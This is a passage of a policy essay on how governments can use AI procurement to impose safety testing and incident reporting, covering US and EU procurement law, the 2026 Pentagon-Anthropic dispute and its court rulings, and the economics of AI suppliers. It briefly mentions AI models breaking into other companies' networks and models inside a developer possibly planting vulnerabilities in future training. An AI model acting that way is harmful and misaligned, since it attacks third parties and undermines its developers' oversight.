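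If a concealed event comes to light one time in ten, and the supplier then loses the $10 million and pays a penalty, that penalty would have to exceed $40 million, twice the value of the order, to make reporting cheaper than concealment. If prompt reporters lost the order only one time in ten, any penalty would be enough. The minimum fee is meant to move the agency and the supplier in that direction. The agency can switch off a dangerous model immediately, and the supplier has a month of income in which to fix it.

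This leaves out several things that would encourage a supplier to be honest, such as its reputation and the False Claims Act, under which a false statement to the government can cost far more than a contract penalty. Other things, such as the risk of state lawsuits, push the opposite way. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. A federal purchasing contract can't protect a supplier from a state lawsuit, so its lawyers will read every report with that risk in mind.

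Employees need protection because a company may decide that an event isn't a reportable incident under the contract, and the engineer who saw it may disagree. If she can send her own report to the office that receives the company's reports without losing her job, the government doesn't depend entirely on the company's reading of the contract.

Suppliers would probably object most to reporting events in models that the government hasn't bought. They could argue, with some justice, that an agency buying a chatbot has no right to know what happens in their laboratories. But suppliers will often offer agencies the next version of the same model, and the break-in happened during a test. One compromise would limit the duty to models that the supplier already sells to the government or plans to offer within a year, and let the supplier withhold trade secrets that aren't needed to understand the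 event. Some events would still go unreported, because a company can change its plans, and a model that it never meant to sell could still attack someone.

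## Legal limits, and the use of purchasing power against a vendor's safety rules

A government has more freedom to set conditions as a customer than as a lawmaker, because nobody has to sell to it. But in the United States, the conditions must help the government buy well and must not punish a supplier for its opinions, and in Europe they must relate to the thing being bought. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to use its buying power to make Anthropic, an AI developer, give up two safety restrictions. Anthropic refused, and two courts have since disagreed about how the Pentagon could respond.

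### Economy, efficiency and speech

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the US Supreme Court said that the government, like a private business, is free to choose whom it deals with and on what terms. Congress has since narrowed that freedom. Agencies must generally hold open competitions and may restrict them only as far as their needs require. If the benefits agency demanded proof that a model can't help anyone make nerve gas, a vendor could protest that the agency doesn't need this proof for a model that sorts claims. The agency could more easily defend a test of how often the model misreads medical forms.

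A president who wants the same condition in every agency's contracts usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which aims to make government buying economical and efficient. Judges have disagreed about how directly a condition must serve that aim. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let President Carter require large contractors to follow his wage and price guidelines. The judges considered it enough that lower inflation among contractors would probably reduce what the government paid.

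The same court set a limit in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). President Clinton had barred agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, arguing that such companies have longer strikes and less experienced staff. The court struck the order down because federal labour law lets employers hire permanent replacements. Federal contractors employed about a fifth of the American workforce, so the judges saw the order as regulation of labour relations rather than purchasing. No statute seems to give AI developers a comparable right to skip safety tests, so the ruling threatens testing conditions less than it did Clinton's order.

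The rulings on President Biden's vaccine mandate are a bigger problem. In September 2021 Biden told agencies to make contractors have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, arguing that fewer absences would make contract work cheaper and faster. Appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits upheld injunctions against the mandate. The Sixth Circuit held that the 1949 act lets the president make the government's own buying efficient, but not regulate the health of contractors' employees. The Fifth Circuit's judges worried that Biden's argument would also let a president order those employees to lose weight. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in April 2023, but Biden revoked it the next month and the court later vacated its opinion. The Supreme Court never decided whether the act authorized the mandate.

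The legally safest conditions for AI are therefore those about the product the government buys. A test of the model behind the claims system is an ordinary check on quality. The government approval that Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted is more open to legal challenge, because developers seeking federal contracts would need it even for releases to customers who have nothing to do with the government. A president could answer that attacks on federal networks cost money no matter whose model is used. That argument is respectable, but Biden's was too, so it may not be enough.

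The Constitution adds a separate limit. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county ended its contract with a rubbish haulier who had criticised its officials. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for their speech, though judges must weigh that protection against the government's interests as a customer.

### European and trade rules

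Article 67 of the European Union's main procurement law, Directive 2014/24, lets public bodies score bids on quality and on environmental and social features as well as price, provided the criteria are linked to the subject matter of the contract. The criteria can concern any stage of a product's life, including how the supplier made it. They must leave room for real competition, and the buyer must be able to check the bidders' answers. Article 70 requires the same link for terms about how the supplier carries out the contract.

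This allows fairly broad safety conditions, because training and testing are stages in making a model. A German agency could give more points to a bidder that had tested its model more thoroughly. It couldn't give points for the bidder's general policy on AI safety, because the directive's preamble rules out criteria about corporate policy. This limit matters less than it seems, because the developer's other customers use the same underlying model and so are covered by the same tests.

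Buyers also can't insist on one certificate. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Netherlands because a Dutch province had asked for coffee with specific fair-trade and organic labels. The province could reward the qualities the labels certified, but it had to spell them out and accept other proof of them. A European tender that accepted only one laboratory's AI test would have the same fault.

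The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which the United States and the European Union signed in the 1990s, also requires members to treat each other's suppliers no worse than their own in the purchases they have listed, and bars technical requirements that create unnecessary obstacles to trade. If the US government bought only models that CAISI had tested, and CAISI tested only American models, foreign developers would have a strong complaint. Accepting equivalent tests from other countries' institutes would resolve that complaint. The agreement's exceptions for national security and public safety would probably cover the most sensitive purchases. China joined the WTO but not this agreement, so these rules don't stop it from favouring Chinese operating systems.

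### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The relationship went well for more than a year, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The Pentagon's terms of use were looser than those for commercial customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

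In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a different reason for each restriction. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could be grave. He objected to mass surveillance partly because, he argued, AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still be an abuse. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic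 was the wrong one.

A Pentagon spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, Fox News reported. The Pentagon's complaint was about who decides how it may use the software. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that his concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the January one to capture Venezuela's president,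 Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

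Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that he was barring any company doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and section 3252, a defence purchasing statute. According to the legal site Lawfare, Congress passed section 3252 after foreign spies used a USB drive to get malware into classified networks. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, and the same day Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer had given staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

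A buyer that walks away withholds only its own business, which in this case was worth at most $100 million a year under the 2025 agreement. Carrying out Hegseth's post would have cut off other companies' business too. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, at least 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value. Anthropic was suing when it made that estimate, but more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted it in alarm.

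### The California judgment

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 act to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a law about covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. In a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version first. The government did not contest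 this but argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, which Lin thought many technology suppliers could do if they wanted to.

Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped safeguards that Congress and the Pentagon's own rules require. The record contained no discussion of less drastic measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott.

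Lin relied mainly on the government's own words in deciding the speech question. Michael's memorandum cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk, and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company.

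The judge rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon "is undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her ruling doesn't oblige any agency to buy Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the same three judges upheld the designation two to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

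The 2018 act has a broader definition than section 3252. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas read it to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He considered it irrelevant that Anthropic had no remote off switch, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever.

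The majority also excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic was able to respond afterwards and Hegseth still ruled against it in June. On speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion because the act lists it beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that, on the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. Every AI developer trains its models, so under the majority's definition the others have no protection except the secretary's judgement about which of them is a risk.

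The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes than on speech. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the judges disagreed about why the government acted. The ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's explanation, because Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term, and Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without losing its clearance. But Anthropic's refusal to allow autonomous weapons doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. Government lawyers also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, which suggests that accepting the term would not have removed the risk. The refusal alone could well have ended Anthropic's work for the Pentagon, but Lin's explanation fits the government-wide ban better.

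Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the company received less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist groups do (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

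For now the designation under the 2018 act stands, but Lin's judgment blocks the section 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and the boycott. Civilian agencies can therefore buy Claude, but the Pentagon excludes it from its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Some contractors may go further than required. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Yet in April, according to news reports in Lin's record, the Pentagon's own NSA was deploying Anthropic's Mythos.

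### Should a supplier have a veto?

Many people who dislike how Hegseth treated Anthropic could still agree that a military shouldn't depend on a supplier's permission. Suppose a ship's defences use Claude to identify incoming threats, and a swarm of drones and crewed boats arrives faster than a sailor can approve each shot. Firing automatically may be lawful, but the contract prohibits "lethal autonomous warfare", and the captain has no time to ask what the phrase covers. Requiring the captain to phone Anthropic first would be worse. Voters also have no way to remove Amodei, as they can a president who misuses the armed forces.

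Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that follows when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit's majority had a similar concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

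The argument is stronger against the surveillance restriction than against the one on weapons. If surveillance law is out of date, fixing it is Congress's job, and a company that writes its own version into a contract is making policy. The weapons restriction is closer to a manufacturer's warning that a product isn't fit for a purpose. At the May hearing Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He meant this as a reason to distrust the vendor, but it is also Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

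Anthropic's restrictions were also weaker than the word "veto" suggests. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor stop it. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic could only have complained or sued afterward. Claude's training separately shapes how it responds, but the Pentagon can test a version for unwanted refusals before deploying it.

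At most, the argument against a veto justifies buying from another vendor. An analysis in Lawfare accepts that Claude raises concerns about the vendor's reliability but still finds serious legal problems with what Hegseth and Trump did. The Pentagon could have ended its contracts, told its main contractors on particular projects not to use Claude, or tried to exclude Anthropic through the normal procedure, which gives a company notice and a hearing. Amodei had already offered to help with the move to another vendor.

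### "Any lawful use" outside the Pentagon

GSA followed Trump's order within hours by withdrawing Anthropic's models from USAi. A week later it published the March draft of its AI clause, which included the licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The licence would have given civilian agencies much the same right that Hegseth wanted for the military. For example, a supplier could not have stopped the benefits agency from lawfully using its model to decide who loses a benefit, even if the supplier's own rules prohibited this.

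GSA dropped the licence in June. The clause in force still overrides conflicting terms of service, so a usage rule that interferes with the government's testing, for example, would not apply. But a supplier's ban on a particular use can probably stand if nothing in the clause contradicts it. A civilian agency may learn through the seven-day notice that a safeguard has been weakened. The Pentagon's standard term, by contrast, rules out the kind of restriction Anthropic wanted to keep.

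The purchasing tools that could make a developer accept safety testing work just as well for making it remove its restrictions. "Any lawful use" is a contract clause, and Hegseth also made it a condition of eligibility. He had other suppliers available, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater", but he was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer. A developer that refuses to remove a safeguard has to expect a rival to accept the terms, and in this case it also had to expect a campaign against its other business.

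If the D.C. Circuit's reading survives, an administration that cared more about safety could also use it, perhaps by arguing that a developer who won't let outsiders test its models is free to "manipulate" them unseen. The next administration could drop that policy and bring back Hegseth's, and developers would have to adapt their products each time. Legislation would be more durable. It would also work through contracts that allow any lawful use, like the Pentagon's, because Congress could impose both of Anthropic's restrictions on every supplier by making the two uses illegal.

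## How the AI market differs from the market for office software

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, and its revenue kept growing. It took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), then $17 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Governments employ many of the world's office workers, so they must have bought a good deal of its office software, but they seem to buy a much smaller share of its AI.

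### What governments are worth to a developer

Part of the reason is how developers charge. Microsoft mostly sold office software by the desk, but AI developers increasingly charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. A clerk who asks a chatbot three questions a day needs the same office licence as a programmer, but uses a tiny fraction of the tokens that the programmer's coding agent uses. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) puts the American public-sector workforce at about 23 million, or around one worker in seven. The public sector's share of developers' revenue is probably closer to one dollar in a hundred.

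The best evidence on that share is what Anthropic's executives said in court in March, which Reuters summarised in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The company expected more than $500 million of recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, including over $150 million from Defense Department contracts. Its total sales were then just over $19 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026), so governments would have made up about 2.6 percent. At the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, $500 million is 0.7 percent. The true share could be higher, because sales to governments were growing too. Before the dispute, Anthropic projected that they would reach several billion dollars a year within five years.

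OpenAI has announced numbers of government users but not its government revenue. More than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT. If all had paid the standard licence fee of $15 a month, OpenAI would have received $180 million a year, or 0.4 percent of the $50 billion annualised revenue that Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Most of them were probably paying far less. By contrast, Palantir, the data company that objected to GSA's clause, got 53.7 percent of its 2025 revenue from government contracts, according to TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*.

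These figures can go into the acceptance test, under which a vendor complies if its profit from government sales plus the value of the credential exceeds the cost of complying. Suppose a condition makes Anthropic hold back a new model for 30 days. If the model would have raised sales of $185 million a day by 9 percent from the first day, the delay loses about $500 million in sales, as much as a year of public-sector sales. If the profit margin is the same on both, the profits are equal too.

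| What Anthropic would lose by refusing | Revenue a year | Share of third-quarter pace | Sales boost at which a 30-day delay costs as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its 2025 Pentagon agreement | $100 million | 0.15% | 1.8% |
| All expected Defense Department work | $150 million | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| All expected public-sector work | $500 million | 0.7% | 9% |
| A wider boycott, assumed to cost $3 billion | $3 billion | 4.4% | 54% |

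Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, so an important model could plausibly raise revenue by 9 percent. A developer facing that delay would do better to give up all its government customers, unless it can run the test while preparing the release. But a condition that costs money without delaying the release can be worth meeting. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15 percent in the third quarter, so $500 million of public-sector sales would bring in about $75 million of profit. That would easily justify a testing programme costing $20 million a year, though the $15 million from the Pentagon agreement alone would not.

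The known contracts may understate what governments spend. Poulson, who writes about military technology contracts, notes that the Pentagon often buys AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the FAR and don't appear on the government's public spending website. The frontier developers received their awards through these agreements. Federal AI spending is also rising sharply, according to *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026).

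The Pentagon accounts for most of that spending. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* attributes 1,319 of 1,743 federal AI contracts to it, along with $90.7 billion, or 98.9 percent, of the contracts' total potential value, which leaves about $1 billion for all other agencies. The Pentagon is an awkward choice to lead a campaign for safer AI because it asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to lawsuit records cited in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle 2026).

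Scarce computing power weakens the government's position further. Microsoft could sell a city 10,000 copies of Windows without running short of copies for anyone else, but an AI developer needs computers to answer every question. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on computing power bought under short-term commitments at much higher prices than its long-term deals. If a developer has no spare capacity, a government paying half price uses computers that another customer would have paid full price to use, so losing the government would raise the developer's profit.

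This may not last. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, and will need steady customers to use the capacity it buys. It also gave federal agencies a new discount in October, while capacity was expensive, which suggests it wanted their business for more than immediate profit.

An AI supplier may gain more from a government's approval than from its purchases. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and over 1,000 of them spend more than $1 million a year, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. At the third quarter's sales pace, a government certificate that raised business sales by 1 percent would bring in about $540 million a year, more than all the public-sector revenue Anthropic expected in March.

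The Pentagon dispute gave some indication of how much companies care about the government's view of a supplier. Anthropic said in court filings that a partner had replaced Claude in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, losing the company more than $100 million in expected revenue, and that talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million had run into trouble. The design software company Figma, which built AI features for federal agencies on Claude, warned investors that the designation might harm its own government sales (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026)). However, Anthropic had a strong reason to emphasize such losses in court, and its total sales then grew faster than almost anyone expected. These customers were also reacting to an accusation, so a company that merely lacked a certificate might have lost very little.

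### From a dollar an agency to half price

In 2025 the leading AI developers offered their assistants to US agencies for $1 or less. OpenAI charged $1 per agency for a year of ChatGPT (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*), Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiated these deals through OneGov, its programme for buying software on behalf of the whole government.

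A buyer already paying 47 cents has little room to ask for a discount. GSA estimates the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million employees with access. Like the saving that British schools once negotiated with Microsoft, this figure depends on what the buyers would otherwise have paid, and few agencies would have bought a licence for every employee at the normal price.

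The developers presumably hoped that the staff would come to depend on their products. The codified FAR instructs officials to guard against "buying-in", which means bidding below cost in the hope of recovering the loss later. GSA said it made the deals because agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase. That is reasonable, but the deals also gave the sellers useful information. A developer that hosts its own assistant can count how many officials use it every day, whereas Microsoft could only guess how hard it would be for Beijing to stop using its products. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected vendors to base their renewal prices on usage during the promotional period.

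OpenAI's new agreement runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026, with tokens at half the normal price, no licence fee and no minimum order. Anthropic followed on 27 October with 40 percent off and no minimum (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has extended its 47-cent offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

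For an agency whose staff use $2 million of tokens a year at normal prices, the cost of ChatGPT has risen from $1 to $1 million, and Claude would cost $1.2 million. The discount is still good, but it is a percentage of a price that the developer sets. The bill is also hard to forecast. The analyst firm Forrester warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the spending. The agency's better protection is competition between developers. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and most of those savings must have gone to private customers.

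AI developers also have less room to cut prices than Microsoft had with Windows, because answering each request costs them money. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 48 percent of its revenue in the second quarter. If all of that went on answering customers' requests, a 50 percent discount would leave almost nothing, and a 40 percent discount would leave 12 cents for every dollar of list price. Some of it probably goes on training and research, so the real margin is probably wider. But a developer could not sell heavy users a $3 student package for long. The cost of supplying AI to another customer lies somewhere between that of a software licence and that of the $80 desk.

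The best time to ask for changes in conduct was probably 2025, when several developers wanted officials to use their products and were prepared to lose money to make that happen. A developer willing to give up tens of millions of dollars in fees might well have accepted $5 million worth of outside testing as a condition of the deal. By September 2026 GSA had used some of its leverage, since OpenAI's new agreement incorporates GSA's AI terms. The agreement has no minimum order, so agencies can leave whenever they like, which makes a threat to leave more believable. But OpenAI also has no guaranteed government income to protect. GSA could offer a committed order, say $200 million over two years, to developers that accept stricter safety terms, though agencies would then be less free to leave.

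### Rival suppliers

Munich and Schleswig-Holstein needed years to move away from Microsoft. In June 2026 the Pentagon wrote that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Claude in the about three months since the dispute began (Fortune, 2026). The department was boasting, and a "workflow" could be anything from a targeting system to a weekly summary. The last third may also be the hardest to move, as the last fifth was in Schleswig-Holstein. But even half that speed would be remarkable for office software. People instruct AI models in ordinary language, so much of what works with one model works with another, though an agent built around a particular model takes more effort to move.

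According to the price formula, a rival that is nearly as good and easy to switch to should keep prices down. It should also help a government get practices that at least one rival already follows. If one developer lets outsiders test its models before release and another doesn't, an agency can buy from the first. But if the agency wants more than any developer will do, it has no alternative supplier.

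The small number of suppliers makes an eligibility condition risky. Suppose three developers can do a job and each has a 70 percent chance of accepting the condition. If they decide independently, there is a 22 percent chance that no more than one will accept, leaving the agency with a monopolist or no supplier. With six developers the chance is about 1 percent. In practice, developers respond to one another's decisions, so a refusal by one may make the others more likely to refuse or, as happened after Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, quicker to take its place.

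Some AI suppliers are financially tied to one another. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and resell its models, and Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing power to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Rijo. An agency that switches from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini is therefore giving its business to one of Anthropic's shareholders and largest suppliers. Red Flag, the Chinese open-source vendor, had no such ties to Microsoft.

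### Could open-weight models play the part of Linux?

Open-weight models resemble Linux, but for governments the comparison is weaker than it looks, mainly because of running costs and the rules on foreign models. Will, reporting the comments on GSA's clause, describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, made the comparison and urged the protection of such models. The companies argued that these models let customers avoid lock-in to a single provider.

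Linux could run on computers that an office already owned, but a large AI model needs expensive processors, and an agency that works 40 hours a week leaves them idle for three-quarters of the time. If the servers and engineers cost the agency $1.2 million a year however much it uses the model, running its own model saves money only once a developer would charge more than that for the same number of tokens. OpenAI's 50 percent discount doubles the number of tokens the agency must use to reach that point. The agency could share servers with others, or pay a cloud company to run the model, but then it depends on a supplier again.

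The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed American ones. This lag matters little for sorting claims but a good deal for defending networks against attackers who use the newest models. American agencies also can't freely use the Chinese models, because the exception to GSA's foreign-control rules doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the parameters. Developers therefore know that a federal official who threatens to switch would have to accept a weaker model than the best one available. The threat is more believable from governments without such rules, and Singapore already adapts open-source models for sensitive work.

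Making a safety test a condition of sale creates another difficulty. White House officials said in August that the government would review only closed models for security risks, though this could change as the technology advances. If agencies require that review, they can't buy untested open-weight models, so they can't credibly threaten to switch to them. If agencies exempt open-weight models, developers that submit to testing must compete against untested products.

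Carrying out the threat also creates safety risks. When a developer hosts its own model, it can filter dangerous requests, watch for misuse, repair a weakness or, as Anthropic did in June, switch the model off. A government that downloads published parameters has to do all this itself. Anyone who obtains the files can also train the model to ignore its remaining restrictions, and the publisher can't recall the files.

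How much this matters depends on the job. A benefits agency's clerks are unlikely to ask a claims system for help with a cyberattack, so losing a filter against such requests does little harm. Running its own copy also lets the agency keep using the version it tested until it decides to change. The companies behind the July letter also argued, fairly, that closed models are not inherently safe and can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The harm is greater for a model that acts on its own or has dangerous abilities, which is where a government would most want to influence the developer. Threatening to switch to a model with fewer safeguards unless the developer improves its testing is a weak threat, because the developer can see that the government would be worse off if it followed through.

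### What happens inside the developer

Chinese officials who worried about Windows could at least look for the danger in the product, but some of the most serious risks from AI arise before there is a product to sell. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. Misbehaviour by these models inside the company could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future ones, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An agency that buys Claude to summarise claims has a contract for the finished model, and any such damage would have occurred before the agency received it.

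An AI developer would find a condition on how it does its research harder to accept than a product test. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as describing a business plan built on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. He notes that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. By his account, the company will accept evaluators working inside it, but will adopt other measures to slow development only if the whole industry does.

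In terms of the acceptance test, an evaluator requires Anthropic to pay some salaries and give up a little secrecy, while slowing down alone could lose it the market. A purchasing rule can apply the same condition to every bidder, which removes part of the fear of losing the market. But the rule doesn't reach competitors that don't sell to governments, and with about 1 percent of revenue at stake, a company would lose little by giving up government sales to avoid it.

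In its contracts with frontier developers, the Pentagon asks for help understanding the risks of their next generation of models, to avoid "strategic surprise" (The Intercept, 2026). This is milder than a condition the developer must meet, because the Pentagon buys the help as a service, and other agencies could do the same without any new law. The weakness is that the developer assesses itself. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, questioned whether companies whose models had broken into other companies' networks were fit for the task.

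Anthropic also may not decide purely on profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the responsible development of AI. Such a company might accept a safety condition that loses money, or refuse a profitable contract on principle, as the Pentagon has already seen.

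The speed of updates causes more practical trouble. Microsoft released a new version of Office every few years, so a city could evaluate a version, buy it and use it for most of a contract. If a developer replaces its main model every three months, OpenAI's 27-month agreement will cover nine models, and an agency that spends nine months on a competitive purchase will sign a contract for a model three versions newer than the one it tested. The government therefore has to check the developer's testing process and repeat a shorter test on each version, which means regulating the developer's conduct, with all the difficulties of doing so through a contract.

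### Buying together

OneGov is already a large buying group. OpenAI's new agreement covers state, local and tribal governments as well as federal agencies, so a city like San Antonio can now buy at the federal discount. If GSA's AI terms also apply to a city's orders, the city gets protections it could never have negotiated alone. But nobody in the group has promised to buy anything, so a developer that refused a new condition would risk only orders it doesn't yet have.

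Several countries acting together could put more of a supplier's revenue at stake. In March, Anthropic expected $500 million a year from the public sector. Suppose other governments spent three times as much on its models, bringing the total to $2 billion. That would still be only 3 percent of its annual revenue at the third quarter's pace. But by the earlier calculation, refusing a 30-day delay would make sense only if the delay meant forgoing a 36 percent boost in sales, up from 9 percent. Anthropic would probably accept most testing conditions short of an open-ended ban.

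The group would also take into account the benefits of safer models to other countries, which a single buyer tends to neglect. If Britain persuades a developer to test a model more thoroughly, Japan gets the safer model without having asked for anything. Each government therefore has a reason to let another do the bargaining and accept any higher price or delayed delivery. Discounts do not spread in this way. Israel wanted the discount Thailand had received, and Microsoft had good reason to refuse. A developer that has already changed its testing for one government, however, loses almost nothing by offering the same assurance to the rest.

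Without signing a joint contract, the countries could agree on one set of tests, accept each other's results, and each write the same requirement into its own purchases. One round of testing would serve every member, much as FedRAMP's baseline serves many agencies. A common definition of a reportable incident would help in the same way, and a warning from one government could reach the others within a day.

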